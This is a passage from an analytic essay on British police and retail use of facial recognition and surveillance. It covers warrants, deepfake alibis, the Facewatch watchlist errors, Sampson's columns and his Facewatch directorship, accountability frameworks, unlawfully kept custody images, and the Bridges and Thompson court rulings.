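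The book's introduction, which Ferguson also published as *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* (2026), argues that American search warrants give the police access rather than keep them out. The police need only show probable cause, a low standard, and they control what the judge sees. Ferguson imagines a student couple who leave a state that bans abortion to get one elsewhere. Their web searches, phones, car navigation and the cameras they pass all record the trip. Before these devices existed, an officer would have had to know about the journey and follow them. This is a stronger version of Sampson's point that the definition of "wrong" can change after the equipment is in place, because the equipment now records nearly everything.

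The US Supreme Court has since strengthened one of the protections that Ferguson finds inadequate. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the police had used a geofence warrant to ask a company which phones were near a place at a certain time. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the court ruled six to three that obtaining this location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

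That reasoning might extend to chatbot conversations, although the case was about location. Extending it would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI had a warrant, and a conversation can be constitutionally protected without being privileged. Nor would it answer Ferguson's main objection, because if warrants are too easy to get, requiring them more often will not stop many searches.

Ferguson therefore wants new legislation and local control of police technology as well as stronger constitutional rules. He also wants devices designed so that only users can read or keep their data. This would protect people better than rules about police access, because the police cannot demand records that no longer exist. But the same records would also be missing when they could identify a murderer or clear an innocent suspect, and Ferguson acknowledges that the data does both. *Incriminating Ourselves*,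 a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises its legal analysis but criticizes it for offering readers few practical ways to reduce their exposure.

Ferguson's argument may not fully carry over to Britain, where the Fourth Amendment does not apply and courts also ask whether an intrusion on private life is proportionate. But *FGD* suggests that his worry is relevant there too. A judge approved the download of the complainant's phone, and the defence had already seen the results by the time the Court of Appeal thought the order might have been too broad.

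### When the footage may be fake

As the police rely more on other people's footage, it matters more whether that footage is real. In his November 2025 column *Policing deepfakes*, Sampson imagines a murder defendant with a false alibi. Pictures from several phones show him at a party hundreds of miles away, friends say he was there, and police number-plate records place his car nearby. The pictures are deepfakes, and an accomplice drove a similar car with copied plates, so a genuine police record supports the fake pictures.

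Under English law, a defendant does not have to prove an alibi, and the jury must acquit unless the prosecution makes it sure that the alibi is false. This makes the prosecution's task harder than Sampson suggests when he writes that the defendant only has to show that the alibi is likely to be true. A deepfake supporting an alibi therefore only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt.

English criminal courts have no special test for deepfakes. The side that relies on a disputed recording has to produce some evidence that it is genuine, and the jury decides how far to trust the recording. The best evidence is often testimony from the person who made the recording, together with the original file and a record of everyone who has handled it. Experts can examine the file for signs of editing, and investigators can compare it with phone records or other cameras. In Sampson's example, the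 police would do better to question the friends separately and look for independent footage of the driver than to rely on software that detects fakes.

Doorbell clips and social media posts often arrive without much of this history. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Seeing isn’t always believing* reports that Mr Justice Waksman has advised lawyers in civil cases to look closely at where documents came from, and that he considers documents introduced by only one side riskier. Civil procedure can also help a forger whose opponent is inattentive. Under the rule quoted in the International Bar Association's *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI*, a party is taken to accept that a disclosed document is authentic unless it serves notice demanding proof.

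Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. Hany Farid, who co-founded a company that detects fakes, told Axios that lawyers could falsely claim that police body camera footage had been altered (*Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence*, 2025). He thought the tactic might work where people distrust the police. A force that keeps the original files and a clear record of access can rebut such a claim, so good record-keeping protects the police as well as defendants.

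British proposals so far deal with only parts of the problem. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), updated guidance for judges acknowledges that people use AI to fake text, images and video, but notes that courts "have always had to handle forgeries". In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on the legal presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Changing that presumption would help defendants like those in the Post Office scandal, but it would do little about deepfakes, because the computer that made the fake was probably working correctly.

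The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has consulted on requiring a declaration that nobody used AI to generate the content of a witness statement for a civil trial, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. In *FGD* the Court of Appeal suggested that the police, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules consider similar questions for criminal trials.

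### Facewatch and its watchlist

Shops are among the most important private sources of pictures, and some now run live facial recognition themselves. Facewatch manages the watchlist for shops that use its system. When staff believe someone has stolen or been violent, they submit the person's image and an account of the incident. They can do this without the police or a court having decided that the person did anything wrong. Facewatch can then share the entry with other subscribing shops in the area. If a camera at one of them finds a match, staff receive an alert and can watch the person or ask them to leave.

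The Information Commissioner's Office investigated Facewatch and raised concerns about its compliance with data protection law. The company made changes, including limiting its watchlist to repeat offenders and people suspected of significant offences. In March 2023 the regulator accepted that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime and took no further action. It added that the decision was not a general approval of facial recognition in shops.

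Mistakes have continued, and they have different causes:

- **A wrong match:** in 2024 the BBC reported that staff at a Home Bargains store had searched a woman's bag and told her to leave after the system mistook her for a thief. Facewatch later acknowledged the error.
- **A wrong entry:** in 2025 Danielle Horan had to leave two Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester. The system had recognised her correctly, but a shop had put her on the list for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for.
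- **The wrong customer:** in early 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in south London ejected Warren Rajah. Sainsbury's said that the technology was not at fault and that staff had approached the wrong person.

Better software could have prevented only the first of these. The alleged theft in Horan's case was worth about £10, which also raises doubts about the limits Facewatch promised the regulator. A shared list makes such errors worse, because one shop's mistake can exclude someone from several others.

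### Sampson's case for facial recognition in shops

In *Half a million shoplifters can’t be right*, a June 2025 column, Sampson starts from the shopkeeper's right to choose who comes in. Customers enter by implied invitation, which the owner can withdraw. He compares facial recognition with pub watch schemes, in which landlords share pictures of troublemakers. He cites an industry estimate of 20.4 million thefts in 2024, compared with just over half a million in official figures. On those numbers the police hear about roughly one theft in 40, so shops have good reason to try prevention.

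Facial recognition software has to scan every visitor to a shop to find the few on its list. The shop needs a legal basis for scanning everyone, even if the system deletes the other results at once, and the right to exclude a known thief does not settle whether it has one. In *Why retail needs biometrics*, from August 2025, Sampson compares ordinary CCTV to trawling and facial recognition to spearfishing, and wrongly says that if the system is not looking for you, "it doesn't even see you".

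He also stretches the law in *Rebranding will not stop retail crime*, where he argues that a shopkeeper who catches a thief can retrospectively cancel the thief's invitation to enter, turning the theft into burglary. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *R v Collins* in the 1970s. Someone who enters a shop already intending to steal may be a burglar, but the owner's later change of mind does not make them one. Sampson's practical argument for excluding repeat offenders does not depend on this point.

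Sampson's figures are less convincing than his account of the problem. He says some providers' algorithms are more than 99.99 per cent accurate, but doesn't explain what that measures or give a source. If it meant one false alert per 10,000 visits, a chain with a million visits a week would wrongly flag 100 people a week. He blames the occasional misidentification on human error, which fits Rajah's case but not the 2024 one.

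Three of the columns also say that shops have reported reductions in incidents of "up to" 70 per cent. That figure describes only the best results, and the columns do not name the shops or compare them with similar ones. Sampson cites New Zealand's endorsement of the technology in food stores, where an evaluation of a trial in 25 supermarkets estimated a more modest 16 per cent reduction in serious harmful behaviour compared with other stores. That is still a worthwhile benefit, and it supports his case better than the 70 per cent figure does.

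He was more careful in *Caution urged as UK supermarkets check out facial recognition* (April 2025). He told supermarkets that facial recognition is not "plug-and-play", that the law on biometric data is strict, and that a system must pass all three of his tests. He also advised them to choose a supplier as carefully as they would hire an employee, and to learn from retailers that already use the technology.

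Sampson wrote all these columns while he was a director of Facewatch, which sells what he recommends in them. The directorship is disclosed in the author notes at the end of the columns and in a footnote in the 2025 chapter. But he does not mention it in the columns' arguments, so a reader who stops before the author note could take him for a former regulator with no stake in the matter. It is not clear from the notes whether Facewatch pays him or whether he owns shares in it.

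The interest matters most where readers have only Sampson's word, as with the accuracy figure, the 70 per cent figure and the claim that errors are human. They should want independent evidence before relying on any of these. The interest also matters to his advice on suppliers, since a market that favours experienced specialists would benefit Facewatch.

Sampson's directorship at Facewatch does not make his other arguments wrong. Readers can check for themselves what the Code covers, how a fake alibi might work or whether a shop can refuse entry. His directorship also cannot explain his support for police facial recognition, which he expressed in 2021, two years before he joined the company. Facewatch could still benefit if public acceptance of police cameras made shoppers more relaxed about those in supermarkets.

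## What accountability requires of a police force

Sampson expects more of the police than of most organisations that use AI, because officers who mistake someone for a thief can arrest them, while a shop that makes the same mistake can tell them to leave. He argues in *AI is coming to policing* that a force using software to issue uniforms is in much the same position as a council doing so, but that identifying people in the street calls for deeper accountability. He describes police accountability as "less about having the answer and more about having to answer". The police must say what a system does, why they need it and what happens if it goes wrong, and buying a product they can't explain doesn't excuse them from this.

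A deployment is legal if the police have the power to carry it out and stay within that power. It is transparent if they publish what they did, and explainable if they can tell an outsider, in terms they understand, why the system flagged somebody. A force could meet all three conditions and still not be accountable if nobody can make it answer questions it would rather avoid.

Wilding reports that the Metropolitan Police's planned rollout of handheld scanners became public only after Zoë Garbett, a London Assembly member, questioned the mayor about it. The plan may well have been lawful, and the force could presumably have explained it, but Londoners heard about it because an elected politician was entitled to ask.

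An obligation to answer is worth little if a bad answer has no consequences. Sampson also calls for internal and external audits, independent verification, and ways to intervene in time and compensate people. His short definition of accountability leaves out who asks the questions and what they can do about the answers. A framework from his research centre is more specific about both.

### The AP4AI principles

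CENTRIC and Europol, the European Union's police agency, developed the Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI) for police and security bodies. Sheffield Hallam University's case study on the British government's website, *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)*, says the principles draw on consultations with specialists and with more than 6,000 people in 30 countries. The table explains each principle in plain words and gives a question that a force could ask about a live facial recognition van.

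| Principle | What it asks of a force | A question about the van |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Cover the system's whole life and everyone involved | Does the review include the supplier? |
| Legality | Act within the law and published rules | Which power allows this deployment? |
| Explainability | Describe the system so that its audience understands | Can officers tell people why it flagged them? |
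| Transparency | Publish enough for outsiders to judge | How many stops were mistaken or pointless? |
| Independence | Leave oversight to people with no stake in the result | Does anyone outside the force check it? |
| Compellability | Give overseers the records, systems and staff they ask for | Can they insist on seeing the watchlist? |
| Commitment to robust evidence | Keep records that support each claim | Did officers write down their reasons beforehand? |
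| Pluralism | Involve the different groups affected | Did people who live nearby have a say? |
| Conduct | Hold staff to professional standards | Did officers compare the faces properly? |
| Enforceability and redress | Accept sanctions and put mistakes right | Who can halt the deployments or award compensation? |
| Learning organisation | Change practice when something goes wrong | What changed after the last false alert? |
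| Constructiveness | Engage with critics and other views | Did the force respond to objections? |

A force applies AP4AI through a self-assessment tool. If it meets the principles, it gets an "AI Accountability Agreement" that it can show to others. CENTRIC has since worked with the Metropolitan Police and other partners on a British version, AIPAS, and published *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025). Saskia Bayerl, the centre's head of research, describes the AIPAS software as a web application that covers a system from development and purchase to decommissioning. It time-stamps edits, links claims to evidence and produces reports for oversight boards and, where appropriate, the public.

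Time-stamped records would make it harder for a force to invent its reasons afterwards. But a self-assessment is still the force's opinion of itself, which fits poorly with the principle of independence. An outside auditor would need the power to demand the records and reject the force's conclusions.

There is also little evidence that police forces use these tools. The AP4AI case study doesn't name a force that has adopted the framework, and there seems to be no published evaluation showing that either tool led a force to change or cancel a deployment. The Met helped design AIPAS, which shows interest but not that the tool has constrained what the force does.

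### An afternoon with a van

Suppose the Met plans to park a van outside a busy station for an afternoon. Under national police guidance, a senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises the deployment in writing. Critics can then ask a named person why the van is there and why something less intrusive would not do. But that officer works for the force that wants the deployment, whereas a magistrate or judge must approve most search warrants. Outside approval for every van would be slow, so a reasonable compromise would be for an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of authorisations, including some that led to no arrests.

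The force must next decide whom to put on the watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police's policy for leaving this too much to individual officers. Each name needs a more specific reason than "wanted". Wilding found that police watchlists had included hundreds of children, some as young as 12. Some may have been missing and in danger, which would be a good reason to look for them, but no one can tell that from a total. A force could publish how many children it listed, and why, without naming them.

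Deleting the watchlist within a day protects the people on it but also removes the best evidence of whether the force had good reasons to list them. The force could delete the working list from the van and keep the reasons for each listing, the source of each picture and the authorisation under restricted access. It should also record each false alert and each stop, including how long the stop lasted.

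Sampson raised a harder problem in a 2023 interview for Computer Weekly's *Outgoing police tech watchdog warns of declining oversight*. If the police could switch on face searches across a whole city's cameras to find a missing child, they would have to convince people that they had used the searches only during the emergency. Unlike arrest figures, an automatic log of every activation and watchlist could prove this, as long as someone outside the force can inspect it and officers can't edit it.

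Several bodies can already ask for such records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can require information from a force, inspectors can examine how the force works, and a court can order disclosure in a case before it. In London, the mayor and Assembly can question the Met's leaders. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner can encourage a force to follow the Surveillance Camera Code but can't order it to. Breaching the Code is not an offence in itself, although a court can take a breach into account.

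According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, ICO audits of police facial recognition found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". The ICO wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training, and proper records of where personal information came from and who received it. Without those records, a force can't give reliable answers about that information, even if it wants to.

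The system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime activist, and Met officers stopped him, questioned him for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. Anyone wrongly flagged can complain to the force and ask for an outside review of how it handled the complaint. They can also request their data, take a data protection complaint to the ICO, or sue. Thompson joined a High Court challenge to the Met's policy. The challenge failed in 2026, but it concerned whether the policy was lawful, which is a separate question from whether someone is owed compensation for a particular stop.

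These routes take time and sometimes money, and most people would not sue over a 20-minute delay. A force could do more at little cost by giving anyone it stops because of facial recognition a note that states the reason, gives a reference number and explains how to complain. The note would be even more useful after a search of stored images, when there is no van to show that police used the technology. Alvi Choudhury found out that software had suggested him as a burglary suspect only after he complained about his arrest. A claim under the Human Rights Act normally has to start within a year, so someone who never learns about the search may lose the chance to bring one.

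### The photographs the police kept

Custody photographs are a good test of police accountability because the High Court ruled clearly in 2012 that the policy for keeping them was unlawful. The case, *RMC and FJ*, concerned a woman and a 12-year-old boy whom the Met had arrested and photographed but never charged. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* explains that the policy treated unconvicted people the same as convicted ones, and that the six-year retention period was disproportionate.

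The judges expected a new policy within months. The police had some discretion over which pictures they could justify keeping, but they could not carry on as before. Later accounts, including one in Infosecurity Magazine, wrongly say the judges ordered the police to delete every picture of an unconvicted person.

Instead, the police made the custody images searchable by facial recognition. Wilding reports that in spring 2014 the first biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, learned at a meeting of police chiefs that forces had uploaded 12 million of the images to the Police National Database. The facial recognition search had gone live five days earlier. MacGregor had asked the police to keep him informed, and he wrote to warn them of "difficult legal, political and other problems". Police ran 3,360 searches that year, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and, after a software upgrade, 85,000 in 2022.

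The Home Office finished its review of the policy in 2017, five years after the ruling. The review let unconvicted people apply to have their pictures deleted, according to Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database*. The police were supposed to agree unless they needed the picture for policing and had an exceptional reason to keep it. This test was fairly strict, but it applied only to people who asked.

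Police Professional's *Lack of automatic custody image deletion ‘unacceptable’* reports that a committee of MPs called the arrangement unacceptable in 2018, partly because people might not know they could apply for deletion. The MPs also pointed out that DNA and fingerprints had better protection. The review had told forces to check and delete photographs themselves, but Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared* reports that 11 of 17 forces inspected over two years during Sampson's term deleted them only if someone applied.

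Nobody has published a reliable count of the pictures that the police should have deleted. In February 2022 Lee Freeman, who led the National Police Chiefs' Council's work on records, warned chief constables that the police might be unlawfully keeping an estimated 19 million images. That is about the size of the whole national database, so his figure probably included many pictures of convicted people that nobody had reviewed. Sampson estimated "several million" in February 2023 and "well over" three million that October. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Computer Weekly.

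The estimates differ for the same reason that the police gave for not deleting the pictures. The database stores a photograph with the record of a person's contact with the police, without a reliable link to the outcome of the case, so a bulk deletion tool couldn't identify which pictures to delete. Separate forces may also hold copies, which would remain on their computers after a picture was removed from the national database.

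This explains the delay but is a weak excuse for it. Sampson replied that it "can't possibly be a defence because you built it". His 2025 chapter cites *Catt v UK*, a 2019 judgment about police records of a peaceful protester, in which the European Court of Human Rights refused to let a state keep people's data because the database it had built was hard to edit. The police also found the means to upgrade the search while the deletion problem remained.

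The police could have reduced the harm without first sorting millions of records. Before sending a search result to an investigator, staff could check how each candidate's earlier case ended. If the person had no conviction and the force had no recorded reason to keep the picture, staff could withhold and delete it. This would slow some investigations and lose some leads, but staff would check only a few faces at a time.

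Such a check might have prevented Choudhury's arrest. His photograph dated from 2021, when someone attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect but never charged him. If the police had deleted the photograph, even biased software could not have returned it.

Some of the unlawfully held pictures have also reached live watchlists, according to Sampson's chapter. The person pictured may now be wanted for good reason, even if the police should have deleted the old photograph they are using. In its first audit of police facial recognition, the ICO accepted that forces could show the "lawful provenance" of their watchlist images. It did not respond when Computer Weekly asked how forces kept unlawfully held custody pictures off the lists.

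In 2026 police forces still deleted custody images mainly on request. They also had a duty to review the images, but had often neglected it. Jones (2026), in *Police Custody*, a written answer to Parliament from the policing minister, said forces must keep images only where necessary and proportionate, and promised a new legal framework for retention. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), on the website of Choudhury's solicitor, Iain Gould, encouraged unconvicted people to apply for deletion. Bot Mutiny reports that in November the police inspectorate found forces had still kept custody images they should have deleted.

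Three commissioners, a parliamentary committee and a court had questioned the policy by then, and the police had answered them all. But there was no enforcement, and no one set a date by which forces had to stop searching pictures they couldn't justify keeping.

### The attempt to abolish the Commissioner

The government responded to this patchy oversight by proposing to remove some of it. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the Commissioner's office and the duty to publish the Surveillance Camera Code. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, would have taken over decisions about keeping DNA and fingerprints. Ministers argued that data protection law and other bodies already covered the rest.

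Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, disagreed in a 2023 letter to MPs, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*. He argued that police surveillance raised questions outside data protection, and said he knew of no meaningful plan to deal with them after his office closed. He resigned in August 2023 because delays to the bill had left him without a practical way to continue. The Record's *UK government accused of ‘vandalism’ over abolishing biometrics safeguards* reports that he called the plans "shocking" and "tantamount to vandalism" shortly before he left that October.

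Sampson had commissioned an independent report from Pete Fussey and William Webster, two academics who study surveillance, and he attached their interim findings to the letter. One expert they interviewed said the bill "just deals with extinction". Fussey and Webster found that Parliament would no longer get the Commissioner's annual reports, and that nobody would have the job of raising standards for buying and using public cameras. They also pointed to the national number-plate system, which had grown from a counterterrorism tool into one that helps to enforce clean air zones and parking charges. The Commissioner's office had set up an independent group to advise on its standards. The Act that created the office did not mention this work, so it would not transfer to anybody.

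Fussey and Webster agreed with the government that oversight was fragmented and needed simplifying. Their interviewees thought most of the gaps would close if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner took over the Code as well. The report therefore supports keeping the functions more strongly than it supports keeping a separate office. "Vandalism" is a fair description of scrapping the Code without a replacement, but a less fair one of transferring the DNA casework to an established body led by a senior judge.

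The bill fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. By then the government had appointed Tony Eastaugh as temporary Commissioner to oversee the abolition of the job. In August 2024 he resigned and became interim chief executive of the Police Digital Service, which helps forces buy and run technology. Sampson had joined Facewatch the day after he left the commissionership. Neither move proves that the man was less independent in office, but a Commissioner who may soon work for a supplier or buyer of the technology has a reason to avoid offending it. A waiting period of a year or two before taking such jobs would reduce that risk.

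The abolition had failed, but the government did not immediately fill the post. According to *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*, Francesca Whitelaw became interim Biometrics Commissioner in July 2025. The surveillance camera role stayed vacant until November 2025, when Webster, who co-wrote the report on what would be lost through abolition, took over both roles. For about 15 months, nobody had the statutory job of encouraging police to follow the Code, while their use of live facial recognition grew quickly. Police chiefs also learned of the bias in the national database search a month after Eastaugh left, when there was no Commissioner to tell.

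The vacancy affected individual cases too. The police need the Commissioner's consent to keep DNA and fingerprints from some people arrested for serious offences but not charged. In her final report as Biometrics Commissioner, Whitelaw described a substantial backlog of casework and said that the number of these applications had reached its highest level so far in September 2025. The office may still disappear, since the government now plans to merge it into a new regulator.

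### Whom the police buy from

Sampson's main example of work that would have been lost was his campaign about Chinese cameras. In November 2022 the government told its departments to stop installing equipment at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which can require companies to help the state's intelligence services. Sampson credited his office with helping to bring this about.

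The instruction dealt with security and left open whether public bodies should buy from companies linked to human rights abuses. Hikvision, one of the largest camera makers, has supplied surveillance systems in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The United States restricted exports to the company in 2019 because of its alleged role in that repression, which Hikvision denies. A British force could keep a Hikvision camera off the internet and handle its footage lawfully, but it would still have given the company its business, and data protection law is a poor tool for judging that decision.

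In the 2025 chapter, Sampson says the police should look more closely at their suppliers' trading history and "be more aware of the company they keep". He had found that many weren't doing the basics. In the 2023 interview he said he was shocked at how little forces and councils knew about what their equipment could do and who had sold it to them.

Ethical procurement has to start before the force signs a contract, when it can still choose another supplier. The force could require bidders to disclose who owns them, which governments have bought their surveillance products, and what the bidders did when they learned of abuse. The contract could then let the force end it if an answer turned out to be false, and give independent testers access to the software. These terms should apply to British and American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

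It is hard to decide how close a supplier's link to abuse must be before a force refuses to buy from it. A company that designs software to pick out an ethnic minority is more closely linked to abuse than one whose ordinary cameras reached an abusive police force through a dealer. Excluding both might leave few bidders, and replacing working cameras costs money that a force could spend on officers. A force could reasonably start by refusing new contracts and replace older equipment as it wears out, unless the equipment is also a security risk. It should publish its reasons, because the public is paying the supplier.

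### Who checks the watchdogs' AI?

The bodies that oversee the police may also use AI, and Sampson's book has an essay on who oversees that AI. Suppose a complaints body trained software on its past decisions to sort new cases by urgency. If its staff had rarely upheld complaints about facial recognition, the software might rank similar complaints as the least urgent. Each complainant would see only a delay, and no one would notice the pattern from a single case file.

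Existing institutions can check one another, whereas adding another watchdog above the first would only move the problem up a level. Courts can review a watchdog's decisions, Parliament can question its leaders, and the ICO can examine how it uses personal data. If the ICO itself uses the software, it would need an outside auditor. That auditor could take a random sample of the complaints the software ranked lowest, give them to experienced staff without the ranking, and publish how often the staff disagreed with the software.

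Watchdogs should also avoid relying on the same software as the police they inspect. If a force's system wrongly matched pictures of two different people, an inspector's copy would probably make the same mistake and appear to confirm the match.

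## Whether Britain needs a surveillance statute

No Act of Parliament sets out when the police in England and Wales may use facial recognition. Parliament has passed detailed rules on DNA and fingerprints, but for faces the police rely on several laws made for other purposes. Ministers used to say these laws were enough. According to Computer Weekly, they said six times in one reply to a parliamentary committee that there was already a "comprehensive legal framework". By December 2025 they had changed their minds, and the Home Office's consultation paper *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* described the existing law as a "patchwork".

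| Source | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | Lets police take steps to prevent and detect crime, including using cameras in public | Whom they may look for, and where |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Allows police to process biometric data only if strictly necessary, and requires an assessment of the risks | Which offences or places justify a deployment |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Requires any interference with privacy or protest to have a clear legal basis and be proportionate | The detailed rules, which courts usually consider only after someone sues |
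| Equality Act 2010 | Bans discrimination and makes forces consider the effect on different groups | How large a gap in error rates is acceptable |
| Surveillance Camera Code | Gives police and councils principles for running public cameras | Who can go on a watchlist, and any penalty for a breach |
| College of Policing guidance | Suggests categories for watchlists and reasons for choosing a location | What happens if a force departs from it, and anything done by councils or shops |

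The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, did not publish its guidance until 2022. Before then, the patchwork of rules did not specify whom a force could put on a watchlist or where it could use the camera. The first court challenge succeeded mainly because of that gap.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's LFR cameras twice, in Cardiff city centre shortly before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist and officers did not stop him. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. It thought that data protection law, the Code and the force's own policies were together enough, and that it was neither necessary nor practical for them to list the offences that could put someone on a watchlist.

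In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld three of his five grounds. The most important was that the force's use of LFR was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention requires. The judges did not object to listing suspects, people wanted on warrants or vulnerable people. But the force's policy also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and none of its documents set criteria for deciding where to use LFR.

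Bridges also won on data protection and equality. The force's assessment of the risks to privacy was inadequate because it had wrongly assumed that it was complying with Article 8. The court also found that the force had failed in its duty to make reasonable enquiries about whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force had never checked, and the manufacturer would not reveal the system's training data. The court did not find that the software was biased.

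One of the failed grounds concerned a policy document that data protection law did not yet require when the deployments took place. The other was proportionality, and this part of the ruling is a serious obstacle for opponents of mass scanning. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become weightier because other people were affected in the same way. Almost everyone who passes a camera is in his position. A court that follows this reasoning may therefore give little weight to the difference between scanning a thousand people and scanning three million, though Parliament is free to decide that the difference matters.

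The ruling did not ban LFR. The court left the police to write better policies and said it did not want to be too prescriptive about their contents. One safeguard it considered "crucial" was the automatic and almost immediate deletion of data about people who did not match. After the College issued its guidance and the police commissioned independent tests of the software, the government treated the problems as solved.

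### The 2026 ruling on the Met

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition (LFR) in the High Court. In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo directs Big Brother Watch and avoids protests where the police use LFR.

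Thompson never got a ruling on the policy in force when officers stopped him. After he and Carlo sued, the Met reviewed that policy and replaced it in September 2024, and later paid him a settlement. In *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, Big Brother Watch credits the case with removing broad watchlist categories, such as "associates" of people already on the list. The claimants then challenged the new policy instead.

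The Met's policy allows live facial recognition (LFR) in only three situations: in areas where crime is high or missing people are likely to be, to protect major events and important infrastructure, and in places where specific intelligence suggests a person on a watchlist is likely to be. The argument in court was about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on. A hexagon can be a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police area.

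The claimants argued that this ruled out very little of the city. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that 47 per cent of the Met's area counted as a hotspot. The police can also use LFR on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot, and Computer Weekly reports that Utley thought this added another 38 per cent, for a total of 85 per cent of London. A place qualifies as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter on either of two measures, so a figure near half is less surprising than it looks. If the measures were unrelated, about 44 per cent of places would qualify.

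In April, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They decided that the policy did not give officers so much discretion that its scope depended in practice on their will rather than the law, because the limits on why, where and against whom the police could use live facial recognition applied together. Each deployment also needed authorisation from a senior officer, who had to refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. The judges called this chain of command "a far cry from the whim, caprice, malice or predilection" of one officer.

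The claimants also objected that police could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which sounded like an officer's hunch. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges read the phrase to mean the organisation's collective, evidence-based experience. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the area covered did not settle the legal question. On that reasoning, a policy that allowed cameras in 85 per cent of London could still be lawful if clear rules determined where they could be used.

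This was a clear win for the police on a narrow question. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. They also did not challenge the Met's account of its tests for racial bias, so the ruling is not a finding that the system is fair. The judges declined to consider the fixed cameras in Croydon because they thought this would mean speculating about the future. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist in two places, although each list is supposed to be specific to a deployment. But the case concerned what the policy said, not whether officers followed it.

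Thompson said that he would appeal. No appeal decision had been found by early December 2026.

*AI and Policing*, on the barristers' blog Panopticon, concludes that detailed, careful policies are the easiest to defend. That gives other forces a good reason to write down their rules, but less reason to make them stricter. The Met's policy already lists theft, drugs and immigration offences among the crimes that can put someone on a hotspot watchlist. In *Bridges*, neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal thought the law required a watchlist limited to "serious criminals at large". If the public wants LFR kept for serious crime, someone other than a judge will probably have to set that limit.

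### Sampson's case and a west London council

Soon after the judgment, Sampson argued in *Certainty vs flexibility* that Parliament should make the rules. He thinks litigation is probably the most expensive way to make policy and certainly "the least predictable". Repeated cases also do little for public confidence, even when the police win. The two challenges support him. Nearly three years passed between the first deployment that Bridges complained about and his victory, and more than two between Thompson's stop and a ruling on a different policy.

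Sampson's other example is Hammersmith and Fulham, a west London council that was introducing its own AI surveillance. He describes a system with live facial recognition, aggression alerts and object detection. The council also planned to look for "suspicious shopping activity" and to "auto-enrol" people onto watchlists. Sampson asks what that means, whether the council will exchange facial images with the police or supermarkets, and whether it might eventually use biometrics to enforce parking charges and council tax.

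The Met's victory leaves these questions open, because its policy applies only to the Met. Councils have no general police power to investigate crime. A 1994 Act lets them install cameras to help prevent crime, but Parliament wrote it for equipment that recorded pictures. Councils are also subject to the Code, which Sampson says he repeatedly told the government was "incomplete and incoherent". Automatic enrolment is the most worrying plan he describes. If the software adds people to a list because it classifies their behaviour as suspicious, they could be on it without a police officer or a court having suspected them of anything.

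Sampson also cites the case of Geoffrey Peck to show what can happen when a council promotes its cameras. In 1995 a CCTV operator in Brentwood, Essex, saw Peck with a knife during a suicide attempt and alerted the police, who got him help. The council then released pictures from the footage to publicise the scheme, and people who knew Peck recognised him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2003 that this had breached his right to a private life. The camera may have saved his life, and the council had the power to install it, but the council lacked proper safeguards on its use of the footage.

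Sampson wants to end this "postcode patchwork", in which the rules depend on where someone is. He is right that people should not need to know which borough they are in to know who can put them on a watchlist. But some local variation is acceptable. Residents of one borough may want LFR and those of another may not, and the Court of Appeal accepted in *Bridges* that a local policy can provide an adequate legal framework. An Act could set the same minimum protections everywhere and still let a council decide not to use the technology.

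### The risk of the wrong law

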